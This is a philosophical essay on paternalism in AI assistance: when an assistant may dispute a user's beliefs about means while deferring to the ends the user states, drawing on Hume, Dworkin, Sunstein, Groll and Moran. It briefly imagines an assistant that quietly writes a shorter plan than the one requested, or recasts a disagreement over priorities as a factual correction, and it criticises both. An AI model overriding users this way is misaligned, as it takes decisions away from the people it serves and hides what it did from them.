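# Authority over ends and fallibility about means: when an AI assistant may dispute a user's value claims

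## What does it mean to defer on ends but not on means?

Users of AI assistants often explain a decision by naming something they care about. In philosophy, an end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something they want because they believe it will bring about an end. On one view of good advice, the person asking has the last word on the ends, and the adviser may argue about the means. This view has old roots in moral philosophy, and most of its modern vocabulary comes from the debate over paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good.

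A user might write, "Health matters most to me, so I am doing a ten-day juice fast." The first clause states an end. It is a value avowal, meaning a first-person statement of what one cares about. The second clause announces a choice. The word "so" implies a belief that the user doesn't state, that ten days on juice will be good for their health. This is an instrumental belief, meaning a belief that a given choice will serve a given end.

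On this view, the user has authority over the end expressed in this sentence, so an assistant should not argue that career or pleasure ought to come before health. But the user can be wrong about the instrumental belief, so an assistant may dispute it, for instance by explaining what such fasts do to the body. The user still decides whether to fast after hearing the evidence.

Something close to this already appears in documents about how AI models should behave. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of good conduct, says that when a request has risks the user may have overlooked, the model should make the risks clear "and then respect their choice", because users have to live with the consequences. The same passage describes users as adults "capable of determining what is good for them". That phrase is ambiguous, because a person can decide what counts as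 good for them and still be mistaken about what will produce it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, scores the two behaviours on separate scales. On the value manipulation scale, an assistant loses five points for pressing a user to abandon a stated value and three for subtler steering, such as unsolicited counterarguments. On the misinformation scale, it loses ten points for treating a false statement as fact and seven for letting one pass without comment. So an assistant should not challenge the juice-faster's concern for health, but should say so if the fast will not help. The misinformation scale fits this example imperfectly, though, because it covers inaccurate statements and the juice-faster has only implied one.

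### Where the view comes from

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, uses nearly the same example: we wish to be healthy, he writes, and we choose the acts that will make us so. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. He takes healing as given and works backwards, as if analysing a geometrical construction, from the end to whatever would produce it, then to whatever would produce that, until he reaches something he can do now. If he meets an impossible step, he gives up the search. The juice-faster has presumably gone through some short chain of this kind, and a mistake can enter at any link. (Scholars dispute whether "means" is the right translation of Aristotle's Greek, and many hold that he did allow reasoning about ends.)

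Aristotle does not defer to people about their ends, though. In the next chapter he argues that each person wishes for what seems good to them, but only a good person reliably wishes for what is good. A bad person may wish for anything, much as a sick person finds the wrong foods wholesome. The view therefore takes its structure from Aristotle, with ends fixed and means open to reasoning, but he rejects its claim that people have authority over their ends.

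David Hume's account of the passions supports deference on ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that a passion is not a copy of anything and so cannot be an inaccurate copy. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, makes no claim that could be false. A passion can be unreasonable only through a judgment that comes with it, when the person supposes that something exists when it does not or chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume adds, the judgment is unreasonable and the passion is not. He gives the example of wanting a piece of fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent; "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." The juice-faster wants the fast as a means to something else, so on Hume's account the wish for it should lapse once they see that it will not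 work.

Hume's argument has two limits that matter for an assistant. If he is right, an end cannot be false, but it doesn't follow that people always describe their own ends correctly. He also thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's "own acknowledg'd lesser good" to a greater one. An assistant relying on Hume would therefore find no mistake to correct in a user who knowingly puts fasting ahead of health.

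The modern version comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how choices are presented, without removing any option, to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares this with a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination and the device recommends a route meant to be better than the driver's own, so it is paternalistic about means and not about ends. One of his examples is close to the juice-faster. Meredith wants to lose weight without giving up the foods she enjoys. When restaurants begin printing calorie counts, she sometimes orders differently and is glad of it. Sunstein accepts that this is a mild form of paternalism, and he offers the phrase as a limit on what the paternalist may aim at, not as a defence against the charge.

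The limit works well for Meredith because she had her goal before anyone intervened. Sunstein concedes that it works less well for people who had no settled preference. In one of his cases, a seriously ill man named Thomas is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, declines it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead, and is content either way. So the doctor cannot use Thomas's own judgment to decide which advice to give. An assistant talking to an undecided user is in the same position, and the rule of deferring on ends offers it little help.

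### Soft, hard, weak and strong

Elsewhere, this view is usually called "soft paternalism", a label that covers several different ideas. Bart Engelen (2018), in *Paternalism Revisited*, calls Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism the standard one, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. On that definition, someone acts paternalistically by interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will do that person good. Telling the juice-faster what the evidence shows would hardly meet this definition, although philosophers disagree about whether an unrequested correction can intrude in some other way.

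Dworkin then draws two distinctions that people often confuse. The distinction between soft and hard paternalism concerns whether the person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. A soft paternalist thinks that interference is legitimate only to find this out, and that an informed adult must then be free to go ahead, even across a bridge they know to be unsafe. A hard paternalist thinks that one may sometimes stop even an informed adult.

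A weak paternalist will interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. If someone really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make them wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist holds that ends themselves can be mistaken or irrational, and would impose a helmet even on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in their hair to being safer. In Dworkin's example, a weak paternalist may restrain a person who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not one who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous.

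The spontaneous jumper is rightly an uncomfortable case for the weak view, since most people would grab his arm. A defender of the view can say that he is probably not thinking clearly, but the defender is then relying on the soft paternalist's question of whether his choice is voluntary, and is no longer settling the matter by means and ends alone.

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, which shares its title with the later encyclopedia entry, Dworkin was less sure that the two kinds of mistake can be separated. He describes a jumper who expects to float upwards, an example he credits to Robert Nozick, as having a "cognitive" delusion. He compares the jumper with a driver who knows the injury statistics and doesn't want to be hurt, but still insists that the bother of fastening a seatbelt outweighs the risk. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational, an "evaluative" delusion. He notes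 that the driver, if badly injured in a crash, would probably look back and admit that the bother had not been so great. In a sense, then, the driver is also wrong about consequences, though his mistake is about how he will later feel about what happens, while the jumper's is about what will happen. Dworkin leaves the border between fact and value open and reports only that we are "genuinely more reluctant" to accept interference when the disagreement is evaluative. This describes our attitudes, and a defender of deference still needs to justify them.

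So making a driver wear a seatbelt can be weak or strong paternalism, depending on why the driver leaves it off. Weak and soft paternalists can also disagree about whether to intervene. Dworkin admits in the essay that he too neglects his seatbelt, having made roughly the same calculation as everyone else and then ignored it. He has the right end and the facts but fails to act on them. A weak paternalist has grounds to step in because Dworkin's behaviour defeats his own end, while a soft paternalist may have none unless weakness of will counts as making his choice less than voluntary. The reverse happens with a person who wants to die during a passing depression. A weak paternalist must stand back because the problem lies in the person's end, but a soft paternalist may intervene because the decision may not be fully voluntary.

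Smokers differ in the same way. Dworkin lists one who does not know the risks, one who knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, and one who knows them but discounts a distant danger. He says education is the remedy for the first. It does much less for the other two, which counts against Hume's claim that passions yield "without any opposition" once we see our mistake.

Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, uses "soft" in yet another sense. Soft paternalism influences people's choices without imposing material costs on them, while hard paternalism imposes such costs, for example through fines or bans. This distinction does not depend on whether the person chose knowingly. Sunstein combines it with the distinction between means and ends and gives one example of each combination.

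| | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft paternalism** | Fuel-economy labels | Automatic enrolment in a particular political party |
| **Hard paternalism** | Fuel-economy standards | Criminal ban on same-sex relations |

Sunstein wants governments to stay in the top left cell unless strong evidence on costs and benefits supports something harder, and to avoid the right-hand column. Automatic enrolment in a political party belongs in the top right cell. It counts as soft because people can undo it at no material cost, but it is plainly an attempt to choose their politics for them. An assistant mostly talks and can rarely impose a material cost on anyone, so nearly everything it does is soft in Sunstein's sense, including a patient campaign to persuade the juice-faster that health should not come first. We therefore learn very little about whether an assistant respects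 the user's ends from knowing that its influence is soft.

Engelen attributes the confusion to a difference between two disciplines. Most philosophers use "soft" for interference with choices that are not properly voluntary, while most economists use it for interference that places little burden on the chooser. Other writers treat "soft" and "weak" as synonyms. The law article *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* uses both terms for paternalism restricting conduct that is not substantially voluntary, a definition that does not mention means or ends.

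The popular "soft-paternalist" line combines two views. It tells the adviser to accept people's goals, correct their mistakes about how to reach them, and leave the decision with them. Accepting the goals comes from weak paternalism. Leaving the decision with them comes from soft paternalism in the philosophers' sense, in the form that Dworkin attributes to Joel Feinberg. On this view, one may supply information or point out a defect in someone's reasoning, but a voluntary choice made after that must stand. The juice-faster needs both parts. The weak part stops an assistant from treating an unusual priority as a defect in reasoning and trying to fix it. If the user understands the evidence and decides to fast anyway, the soft part stops the assistant from continuing to obstruct them because the fast defeats their stated end.

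### What would have to be true

Engelen reports one reason for treating ends and means differently, from Julian Le Grand and Bill New, whose book *Government Paternalism* (2015) defends interference with means only. They argue that researchers can test people's reasoning about means against an objective standard such as logic, whereas no experiment identifies people who have the wrong ends. Their claim that outsiders can't know whether someone's ends are wrong is weaker than Hume's claim that there is nothing to know. If ignorance is the only reason to defer, an adviser who came to know a user very well would have less reason to defer. Engelen doubts that ends are beyond criticism, since one can criticise a person's goal by appealing to goals that person holds more deeply.

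Deferring on ends but not on means also requires being able to tell the two apart. For some people, a fast is part of what being healthy means, in the way that telling the truth is part of being honest. Philosophers call this a constitutive means, and evidence about the fast's effects does not obviously bear on it. Sunstein adds that whether something counts as a means or an end can depend on how broadly one describes the end, because almost anything is a means to a good life.

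An assistant has to tell a user's ends from their beliefs about means without seeing their reasoning, often from one sentence. The juice-faster may hold a false belief about what juice does, may have read the evidence and judged it differently, or may want ten days of self-discipline and mention health because it sounds more respectable. These users need different replies, but they may all type the same words. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define that good. An assistant that mistakes an unusual end for a factual error in effect assumes that it may resist the user's preferences and define their good, probably without anyone having intended this.

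## What gives people authority over their own ends?

Hume's argument that an end cannot be false leaves open who settles what a user's ends are and whether anyone has to act on them. To settle both questions, the user needs some kind of authority. Philosophers have offered three accounts of where it comes from: people know their own ends better than anyone else does, they fix their ends by committing themselves to them, or they have the right to decide how to live, whether or not they decide well. Advisers who defer to someone's goals often rely on all three, but only the commitment account gives a reason to treat ends differently from means.

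### Knowing one's own case best

John Stuart Mill gives the best-known argument from knowledge in *On Liberty* (1859). He says that each person cares more about their own well-being than others do, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. He applies a similar thought to a stranger stepping onto an unsafe bridge, in a passage quoted in *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023). If the bridge is certain to give way and there is no time to shout a warning, a passer-by may pull the stranger back, because the stranger does not want to fall into the river. If there is only some danger, nobody but the stranger can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. The passer-by may then give a warning but may not use force, unless the stranger is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

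Mill credits people with knowing their circumstances as well as their feelings, and circumstances mostly bear on means. This makes the juice-faster's case less simple than that of the bridge, which anyone can inspect, though only the stranger can weigh the reason for crossing it. A user might write, "Family comes first for me, so I'm turning down the promotion." An assistant might think that a bigger salary would serve the family better, but the user knows how the children took the last move, what the mortgage costs and how much travel the marriage can stand. The assistant knows none of this, and all of it bears on whether refusing the job will serve the user's end. With the fast, the assistant has probably read more about what ten days on juice does to people in general, but the user knows whether they fainted the last time they skipped a meal.

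If people have authority over their ends because they know them best, the same reasoning applies to means. Each party should defer on whatever the other knows more about, and how much they should defer depends on how much more the other knows. A person's sister may know their priorities far better than a stranger does, and occasionally better than the person does.

The bioethicist Robert Veatch holds that doctors can rarely claim to know what is best for a patient, because medical training gives them no insight into which ends are worth having. In *Medicine and Well-Being*, Daniel Groll, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, partly agrees. A clinician may not think about a patient until minutes before a short meeting, and is then badly placed to judge the patient's goals. (An AI assistant that has read one message is usually in a worse position.) But Groll thinks Veatch goes too far,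 and his main example, from *What Health Care Providers Know* (2011), is persuasive. Horace Johnson, a diabetic with a gangrenous little toe, refuses to let his doctor amputate it, although he could die. If he refuses because he expects the toe to heal by itself, the doctor can cite studies and explain the physiology. If he refuses because he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, no study could prove him wrong, since medical research cannot establish what matters in life. Groll still thinks the doctor knows that Johnson is choosing badly, but she knows it as any sensible person would, not through her medical training.

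Most people will probably agree with Groll about the toe. If so, an outsider sometimes knows better than the person which ends are worth having, and people's knowledge of their own ends cannot be the whole reason to defer to them about those ends. His cases also include disputes about means that evidence cannot settle. If Johnson says that God generally cures people with his kind of gangrene, the doctor can check how such patients fare, but if he says only that God will cure him, she would have to wait and see whether he dies. Many beliefs that users bring to an assistant are like that. "Moving to the coast will make me happier" is a claim about means, but no study can tell the person who wrote it whether it is true of them.

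### Making up one's mind

Someone who is asked whether they think there will be an election this year will think about politics, not about themselves. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) builds an influential theory of self-knowledge on this fact, and Webber's *Knowing One's Own Desires* (2016) explains and criticises that theory. A person can learn about their own beliefs as an observer would, by noticing what they say and do. But usually they work out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, and in reaching a conclusion they form the belief that they then report. Nobody else can find out what they believe in that way. When a belief stops responding to the person's own judgment, they may still discover it from what they say and do, but Moran regards them as alienated from it.

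First-person authority is the special standing people have when they speak about their own minds. On Moran's account, it has more to do with responsibility than with seeing one's own mind clearly. He extends the account to intentions and to many desires. Wanting to change jobs, unlike hunger, depends on what the person believes about the two jobs, and the desire should lapse if they learn that the new one is worse. An end such as putting family before career seems closer to wanting a new job than to hunger. When a user asks herself which of the two matters more and concludes that family does, reaching that conclusion is part of what makes it so, and she is not looking up a ranking she already has.

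Dorit Bar-On explains the same authority differently in *Speaking My Mind* (2004). On her account, a sincere "I'm so glad you came" expresses the speaker's gladness, much as a smile would, although it is also a statement that can be true or false. It would be out of place to ask "How do you know?" because the speaker was not relying on evidence. This account suits values that people hold without having deliberated about them. A father who says that his children come first may never have considered an alternative. Moran's theory also covers people who have not deliberated, provided that their attitude would answer to reasons if they did. On his view, one can reasonably ask the father why his children come first, whereas Bar-On's theory concerns only why it would be strange to ask him for proof that they do.

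The user on the juice fast has as much first-person authority over "I believe this fast will do me good" as over "health matters most to me". In both cases they can speak for their own mind without consulting evidence about themselves. Concluding that the fast is healthy makes it true that they believe so, but it doesn't change the fast's effects, which determine whether the belief is correct. Concluding that health comes first makes it true, at least in part, that it does come first for them. An assistant can therefore accept the user's word on both attitudes and still dispute what they believe about juice. This difference between beliefs and ends is the strongest reason to treat ends and means differently, because it would remain even if the assistant knew the user very well.

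Moran's theory gives a defender of deference less support than they might want. Moran thinks that people settle what they want by considering what is worth wanting, and they can do that badly. The user's commitment settles which end they have, but nothing in the theory makes them infallible about whether that end is good.

Even the claim that commitment settles which end someone has is harder to defend when people are unsure or self-deceived. Webber objects that people's desires do not reliably follow their judgments. Someone may decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Webber also points to a concession in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, where Moran answers critics who questioned how far reason's authority over a person's attitudes extends. Moran concedes that a person can want something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting, and still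 recognise the desire as their own. Webber concludes that people can settle what they want only by asking how attractive a thing is to them, so making up their minds depends on already knowing some of their desires. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he thinks they find these out from the way the world looks to them.

This objection is weaker against statements of value, because saying what one values is not quite the same as reporting a desire. The reluctant cyclist can sincerely say that health comes first for him, meaning that he will count it as a reason against driving. If he then drives, we would naturally say that he has fallen short of what he cares about before we concluded that he never cared.

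Quassim Cassam goes further in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He complains that philosophers have concentrated on trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. He calls knowledge of one's character, one's values or what would make one happy "substantial", and he thinks it is difficult. People get these things wrong, often have motives for getting them wrong, and may have to infer them from their own feelings and conduct. A man may sincerely say that money doesn't matter to him when others can already see that it does. Experiments give Cassam some support, since people who try to list their goals tend to miss several that they recognise when a researcher names them.

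Cassam is right that people can be wrong about their values, which limits the argument from commitment but does not defeat it. A user who writes, "I don't know what matters most to me," may not have decided yet. In that case there is no answer to find, and an assistant that announces one has tried to decide for them. Or they may suspect that they have cared about something for years without admitting it, and a friend might well discover this before they do. Others can also discover that a sincere avowal misdescribes the speaker. The man who is wrong about money has no special authority over what he has cared about up to now, but he still has authority over whether to stand by his words from now on, and an outsider who exposes the mistake cannot make that decision for him.

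### The right to decide

Neither knowledge nor commitment explains why an adviser should let a plainly bad decision stand. Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) compares two patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands what the doctor tells him about the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is and why, believes conspiracy theories about his doctor, and doesn't adequately understand the risks. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so someone else decides for him. That person might also refuse the operation because Carl so plainly does not want it.

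Both men may get their way because they want it, but their wishes count in different ways. Carl's wish is evidence of what is good for him, or part of what is good for him. Forcing the operation on him might do more harm than the tube would do good. Groll calls a wish of this kind "substantially decisive" when it outweighs everything else. Bob's wish is "structurally decisive". It works like an order and removes the question of what is good for Bob from the doctor's deliberation. Van Oosterum finds this approach to paternalism in both Groll's and David Enoch's work and calls it the "exclusionary strategy", after Joseph Raz's idea of a reason that excludes other reasons instead of outweighing them.

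Groll then imagines Bob's doctor telling him that she has decided against the surgery because he does not want it. Bob gets the outcome he asked for but is still rightly annoyed, because the decision was not hers to make. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told the juice-faster that it had considered how much the fast means to them and concluded that they could go ahead.

This right covers the whole decision, including any mistakes about means. Johnson may refuse the amputation because he values his toe above his life or because he has a false belief about gangrene. Likewise, a user who has misread the studies on juice has as much right to fast as one who has read them correctly.

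But the right to make a decision does not include a right to agreement. Groll contrasts orders with claims about what is true. It makes sense to tell someone, "I know that doing what you demand will achieve nothing, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it," but not, "I know that what you say is false, but your saying it gives me a reason to believe it." So the juice-faster has the authority to make an assistant drop the subject, but not to make it agree that the fast is healthy. Groll adds that Bob's doctor may try to change his mind, even though she may not operate. His later chapter *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) opens with Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year. The warnings left her as free as before, whereas a friend who hid her car keys on the night of a concert would make her less free.

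The same reasoning permits argument about ends. If Bob's doctor may try to persuade him that the risk is worth taking, she may partly dispute how he weighs things, and his right to decide is intact as long as he makes the decision. The view that an assistant should keep quiet about users' ends therefore needs a basis other than the user's right to decide, perhaps the ethics of persuasion.

The right may also be narrower than it looks. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, presents Groll as holding that paternalism between competent adults always violates a right. In his 2012 article, Groll is more doubtful because of the case of Eleanor, an employer who asks her staff about banning trans fats from the canteen. They unanimously object, and she imposes the ban anyway for the sake of their health. It seems odd to say that the staff had a right to trans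 fats, since she could have made the same change to cut costs without wronging anyone. Groll suggests that Eleanor goes wrong by treating her judgment as a check on the judgment of people who can judge for themselves. He sees nothing wrong with another employer, Zella, bringing in the same ban because her staff ask for it.

Users are in much the same position as Eleanor's staff. They probably have no right to an assistant's help with a ten-day juice plan, but an assistant that quietly writes a five-day plan instead, because it doubts their judgment, still treats them as Eleanor treats her staff.

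### Mistaken by whose standard?

Groll's verdict on the toe assumes that ends can be mistaken, which requires a standard for judging them. Ben-Moshe compares two patients. The first is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, but the doctor transfuses it during an operation anyway, on the ground that society regards the patient's belief as an error. The second is Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three who is paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a horse threw him. A few days after the accident, fully able to make decisions, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition, because she and the children mattered most. An intern wants to refuse the request, thinking that Mr. R. is not himself.

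Ben-Moshe calls the transfusion external paternalism because the doctor's standard comes from outside the patient's point of view. He calls the intern's proposal internal because her standard is Mr. R.'s own judgments, either those he has long lived by (his "true self") or those he would reach with more imagination or consistency (his "ideal self"). Evidence about the true self comes mostly from the past, like the conversation with his wife. A contradiction can be evidence about the ideal self, for example if Mr. R. wanted to die at once but also said he most wanted to see his son marry next year.

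Someone might reply that they have no more reason to obey an improved version of themselves than to obey a stranger. Ben-Moshe therefore adds that paternalism is easiest to justify when the person could come to recognise the standard as authoritative by deliberating from their present outlook. Coming to accept it through a blow to the head or a sudden conversion would not count. If Mr. R. talks things through over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

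This blurs the distinction between weak and strong paternalism. The intern looks like a strong paternalist because she is questioning an end, but she could defend herself as a weak paternalist would, by saying that she is protecting what Mr. R. really prefers. Ben-Moshe thinks there is a case for dropping the distinction and asking only whether the standard is internal or external. A mistake about means would then be the limiting case, in which the person's present ends need no revision. For an adviser, appealing to the person's own values would matter more than whether the disagreement concerned ends or means.

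That seems a better guide for conversation than a flat ban on discussing ends, but "could recognise" is a loose standard. An adviser can always claim that one more talk would be enough, and Ben-Moshe accepts that such insistence eventually becomes a mistake or a bluff. A persuasive adviser may also create the agreement they claim to have uncovered. He wants doctors who act on this basis to deliberate with the patient at length, to be wary of imposing their own values, and to know the patient well or rely on someone who does, but an assistant with only one message to go on does not know the user well.

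A conflict between someone's choice and their professed values does not prove that the choice isn't their own. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient named Lazaroff, whose choice contradicted his professed values. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande judged that Lazaroff had chosen badly and suggested that doctors may sometimes step in. The chapter replies that people who choose against their own values may still be exercising their autonomy, and that it is hard for others to tell when they are not.

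### What each ground allows an assistant to do

On the argument from knowledge, an assistant that doesn't know the juice-faster's weight, medication or reasons should ask about them before disputing much, though it can say at once what is generally known about such fasts. The same argument would justify challenging the user's priorities if the assistant knew the user well enough.

Commitment protects ends better, because an assistant cannot make up a user's mind for them, however well it knows them. When a user says "health matters most to me," the assistant can work from that end without asking for proof. If the user is wavering, it can ask what they would most mind losing. It should not present an argument about priorities as a correction. Telling the user that career ought to come before health invites them to decide again, and the assistant has no evidence for that claim comparable to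 the evidence about juice.

If the user still wants to fast after hearing the evidence, their right to decide settles the matter, and if the assistant helps, it should help with the plan they asked for. It may decline for reasons other than the user's own good, just as Bob can refuse an operation but cannot oblige a doctor to perform one. Ben-Moshe's test also allows one question about ends, for which the user supplies both the standard and the answer. If the user said last week that they wanted above all to be strong enough for a mountain race on Saturday, the assistant can point out that the fast runs through Saturday and ask which matters more.

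## Where does an end stop and a means begin?

In the juice-faster's sentence, health looks like the end and the fast looks like the means. But the user may want to be healthy in order to run the mountain race, and to run the race because life would feel dull without such things. An end can be a means to a further end, and people sometimes want a means for its own sake as well. An assistant that intends to argue only about means needs a way to tell them from ends.

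### How broadly to describe an end

Sunstein relies on the distinction between means and ends but calls it troubled, and two extreme cases show why. If a person's end is "for life to go well," then all paternalism, however ambitious, concerns only means, because its defenders can always present it as a way to that end. If the end is "to smoke this cigarette right now," then perhaps no paternalism concerns means, because any attempt to help works against the end itself. The same smoker may have both ends at once.

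Somebody has to decide how to describe the user's end, and an adviser who does so can justify almost any advice. An assistant might reason that the juice-faster really wants a good life, that health is one means to it, and that a career is a better one. This reasoning makes a disagreement about priorities look like a factual correction. Another assistant might take the end to be "ten days on juice" and supply a shopping list. Both assistants have replaced the end that the user named, even if neither says anything false about juice.

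Sunstein himself drops the question in hard cases. A person who smokes today and wishes next year that they hadn't has different ends at different times, and he doubts that anyone can say which of them a policy should serve. He would ask instead what promotes the person's welfare over time, on the theory that this is what people really care about. That may be reasonable for a regulator who has to write one rule for millions of people, but it settles the level of description by choosing the broadest one for everybody. Sunstein adds that officials may find it very hard to judge what promotes welfare over time, and counts this in favour of soft measures. An assistant has little except soft measures, so this caution would hardly restrain it.

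It seems better to let the speaker set the level. The juice-faster wrote "so," from which the assistant can infer what the fast is for, and it can discuss whether the fast serves health without moving to a higher or lower level. If the user had written, "I've always wanted to try a ten-day juice fast," the fast itself would be the end, as far as anyone could tell. The assistant could still mention the risks, but it would have no mistake about means to correct. People word things carelessly, and one sentence is weak evidence of how they think. But the user can correct a misreading by saying more, which they can't do if the assistant has privately decided what they "really" want.

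There is another reason not to trace the chain of means all the way to "a good life." Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that health and music are parts of happiness, wanted for their own sake, rather than means to some collective thing called happiness. If he is right, "health is a means to a good life" uses the word "means" differently from "the fast is a means to health." Researchers can measure what ten days on juice does to the body, but if a person counts being healthy as part of living well, no study could show that health fails to contribute to it. So somewhere between the cigarette and the good life, the links stop being causal, and the assistant no longer has evidence to offer about them.

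Information can change a user's ends even at the level the user chose. Sunstein's example is the fuel-economy label on new cars. The American government considered giving cars letter grades for fuel economy, but never seriously considered grading them for acceleration or stylishness. By singling out one feature, a label encourages buyers to care more about it. Sunstein says a government would be concerned purely with means only if it could see everything a person cared about and inform them accurately about all of it. He advises against fussing over this, since most buyers already care about money and the effect on their ends is probably modest. He is probably right about car labels, but an assistant chooses what to mention in every reply. If it mentions the muscle that the juice-faster may lose but never the pleasure of finishing something difficult, it is also telling them which of these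 to weigh.

### Means that are part of the end

Sunstein compares good advice to a GPS device, but he notes that a GPS that forced every car to take the best route would be unattractive, partly because some people enjoy the scenery on another road or feel nostalgic about a longer one. For those drivers the route is part of the purpose of the journey, so a quicker road would not give them more of what they want.

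Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds the same ambiguity in Aristotle's phrase "toward the end," which translators often render as "means." The phrase can refer to an instrument that causes a definite result, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. It can also refer to a constituent, or constitutive means, whose existence counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. If someone cooks dinner for friends in order to have a pleasant evening with them, the dinner is a large part of that evening rather than a separate cause of it.

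Many of the ends that people bring to an assistant are too vague for anyone to work out how to achieve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry gives two examples, wanting a successful career and wanting to be loyal to one's friends. People have to decide what success or loyalty would amount to before they can ask what would bring it about. The entry traces this idea to Wiggins, Aurel Kolnai (*Deliberation Is of Ends*, 1962) and Henry Richardson. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) illustrates it with Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s that cost about half a billion francs. A passenger would sit down at a station, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. A commuter might well want someone to build this, but Millgram asks, "build what?" Nobody could order a single part until the engineers had decided what the thing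 was, and a user who writes "I want to make something of my life" is in a similar position.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this kind of thinking specification, and treats it as an alternative to both applying a rule and finding means to an end. He anticipates the objection that his point is merely verbal, because people may fill in the details of their ends without it being rational to fill them in one way rather than another. His earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, suggests a possible answer, which is that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them. Someone who wants a successful career and also wants to know their children has a reason not to define success as running the company. An adviser can point to this reason without bringing in an outside standard, because it comes from the person's own commitments.

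It is less clear whether people can specify their ultimate ends in this way. Richardson takes seriously the doubt that anyone except a philosopher deliberates about an ultimate end, and sets out to answer it with worked examples. The doubt matters less for an assistant, because people also specify lesser ends in ordinary decisions.

Suppose a parent writes, "Family comes first for me, so I'm taking a better-paid job far away." The children will stay at their current school, and the parent will fly home every other weekend.

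One reason for taking the job is that the salary will pay for things the family needs. This is an instrumental belief, and it could be false. Rent on a second flat and flights home may use up most of the extra pay, and an assistant can calculate whether they would.

But providing may also be part of what this parent means by putting family first. Perhaps the parent's own father worked away for years, and the parent thinks of those years as devotion. Then taking the job is itself an act of putting family first. If the assistant shows that the job will leave the family only slightly better off, it weakens the first reason for taking the job but may hardly affect the second. The second is still affected a little, because a person who wants to be the provider has to provide something. If the extra pay came to nothing, taking the job would no longer count as providing, even by the parent's own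 standard. So a constitutive means can itself depend on a belief about causes, which makes the two reasons hard to separate even when one can name them both.

The assistant might also suggest that putting family first consists in being home for dinner. On Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, this could be a correction, because working out what an end consists in is partly an intellectual problem that people can get wrong, and a self-indulgent person's choices reveal a misconception of the end. On Moran's account of commitment, a parent who concludes that providing is what family loyalty requires has made up their mind a little further, and nobody else can do that for them. Both accounts can be true, since people can make up their own minds badly. But the assistant has no study to cite about what "family first" consists in, so it can offer dinner at home as something to consider and should not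 present it as a finding.

One part of the parent's view does depend on facts outside the parent's mind. "Family comes first" is about the good of other people, and the parent has no first-person authority over what the children want. If the eldest has said that she would rather have her parent at home than move to a bigger house, that bears directly on whether the job puts the family first. The most useful question for the assistant to ask is probably what the family thinks of the plan, which the parent can answer without defending the value.

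The philosopher Agnes Callard disagrees with Wiggins's reading of Aristotle. She argues that Aristotle, like Hume, thought we cannot reason about an end, because we have to hold it fixed while we deliberate. She takes up Aristotle's comparison with geometry. Someone who has to construct a square inside a circle by following the rules has not done it if they merely draw a shape that looks like a square. In the same way, she says, a person wants to become healthy or wealthy in a way that keeps health or wealth good for them. On this reading, the parent who makes a fortune for a family that no longer speaks to them has something that only looks like what they set out to get. So even if the end stays fixed, the means can determine whether a person has achieved it.

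### Ends that change with their price

John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist philosopher, rejected the assumption that people first have an end and then look for means to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he argues in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it would take and what else would follow from it. For example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall could injure her badly. She decides the lake isn't so attractive after all. Her end has changed because of what she learned about the ditch, although she has learned nothing new about the lake.

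The instrumental principle tells people to take the necessary means to their ends. Many philosophers read it as a demand for consistency, which a person can satisfy either by taking the means or by giving up the end. So when an assistant shows someone on a juice fast that it will not improve their health, it has not shown them what to give up. They may drop the fast, or they may realise that they wanted the discipline all along. Similarly, someone who learns that a mountain race would take six months of training may start training or lose interest in the race.

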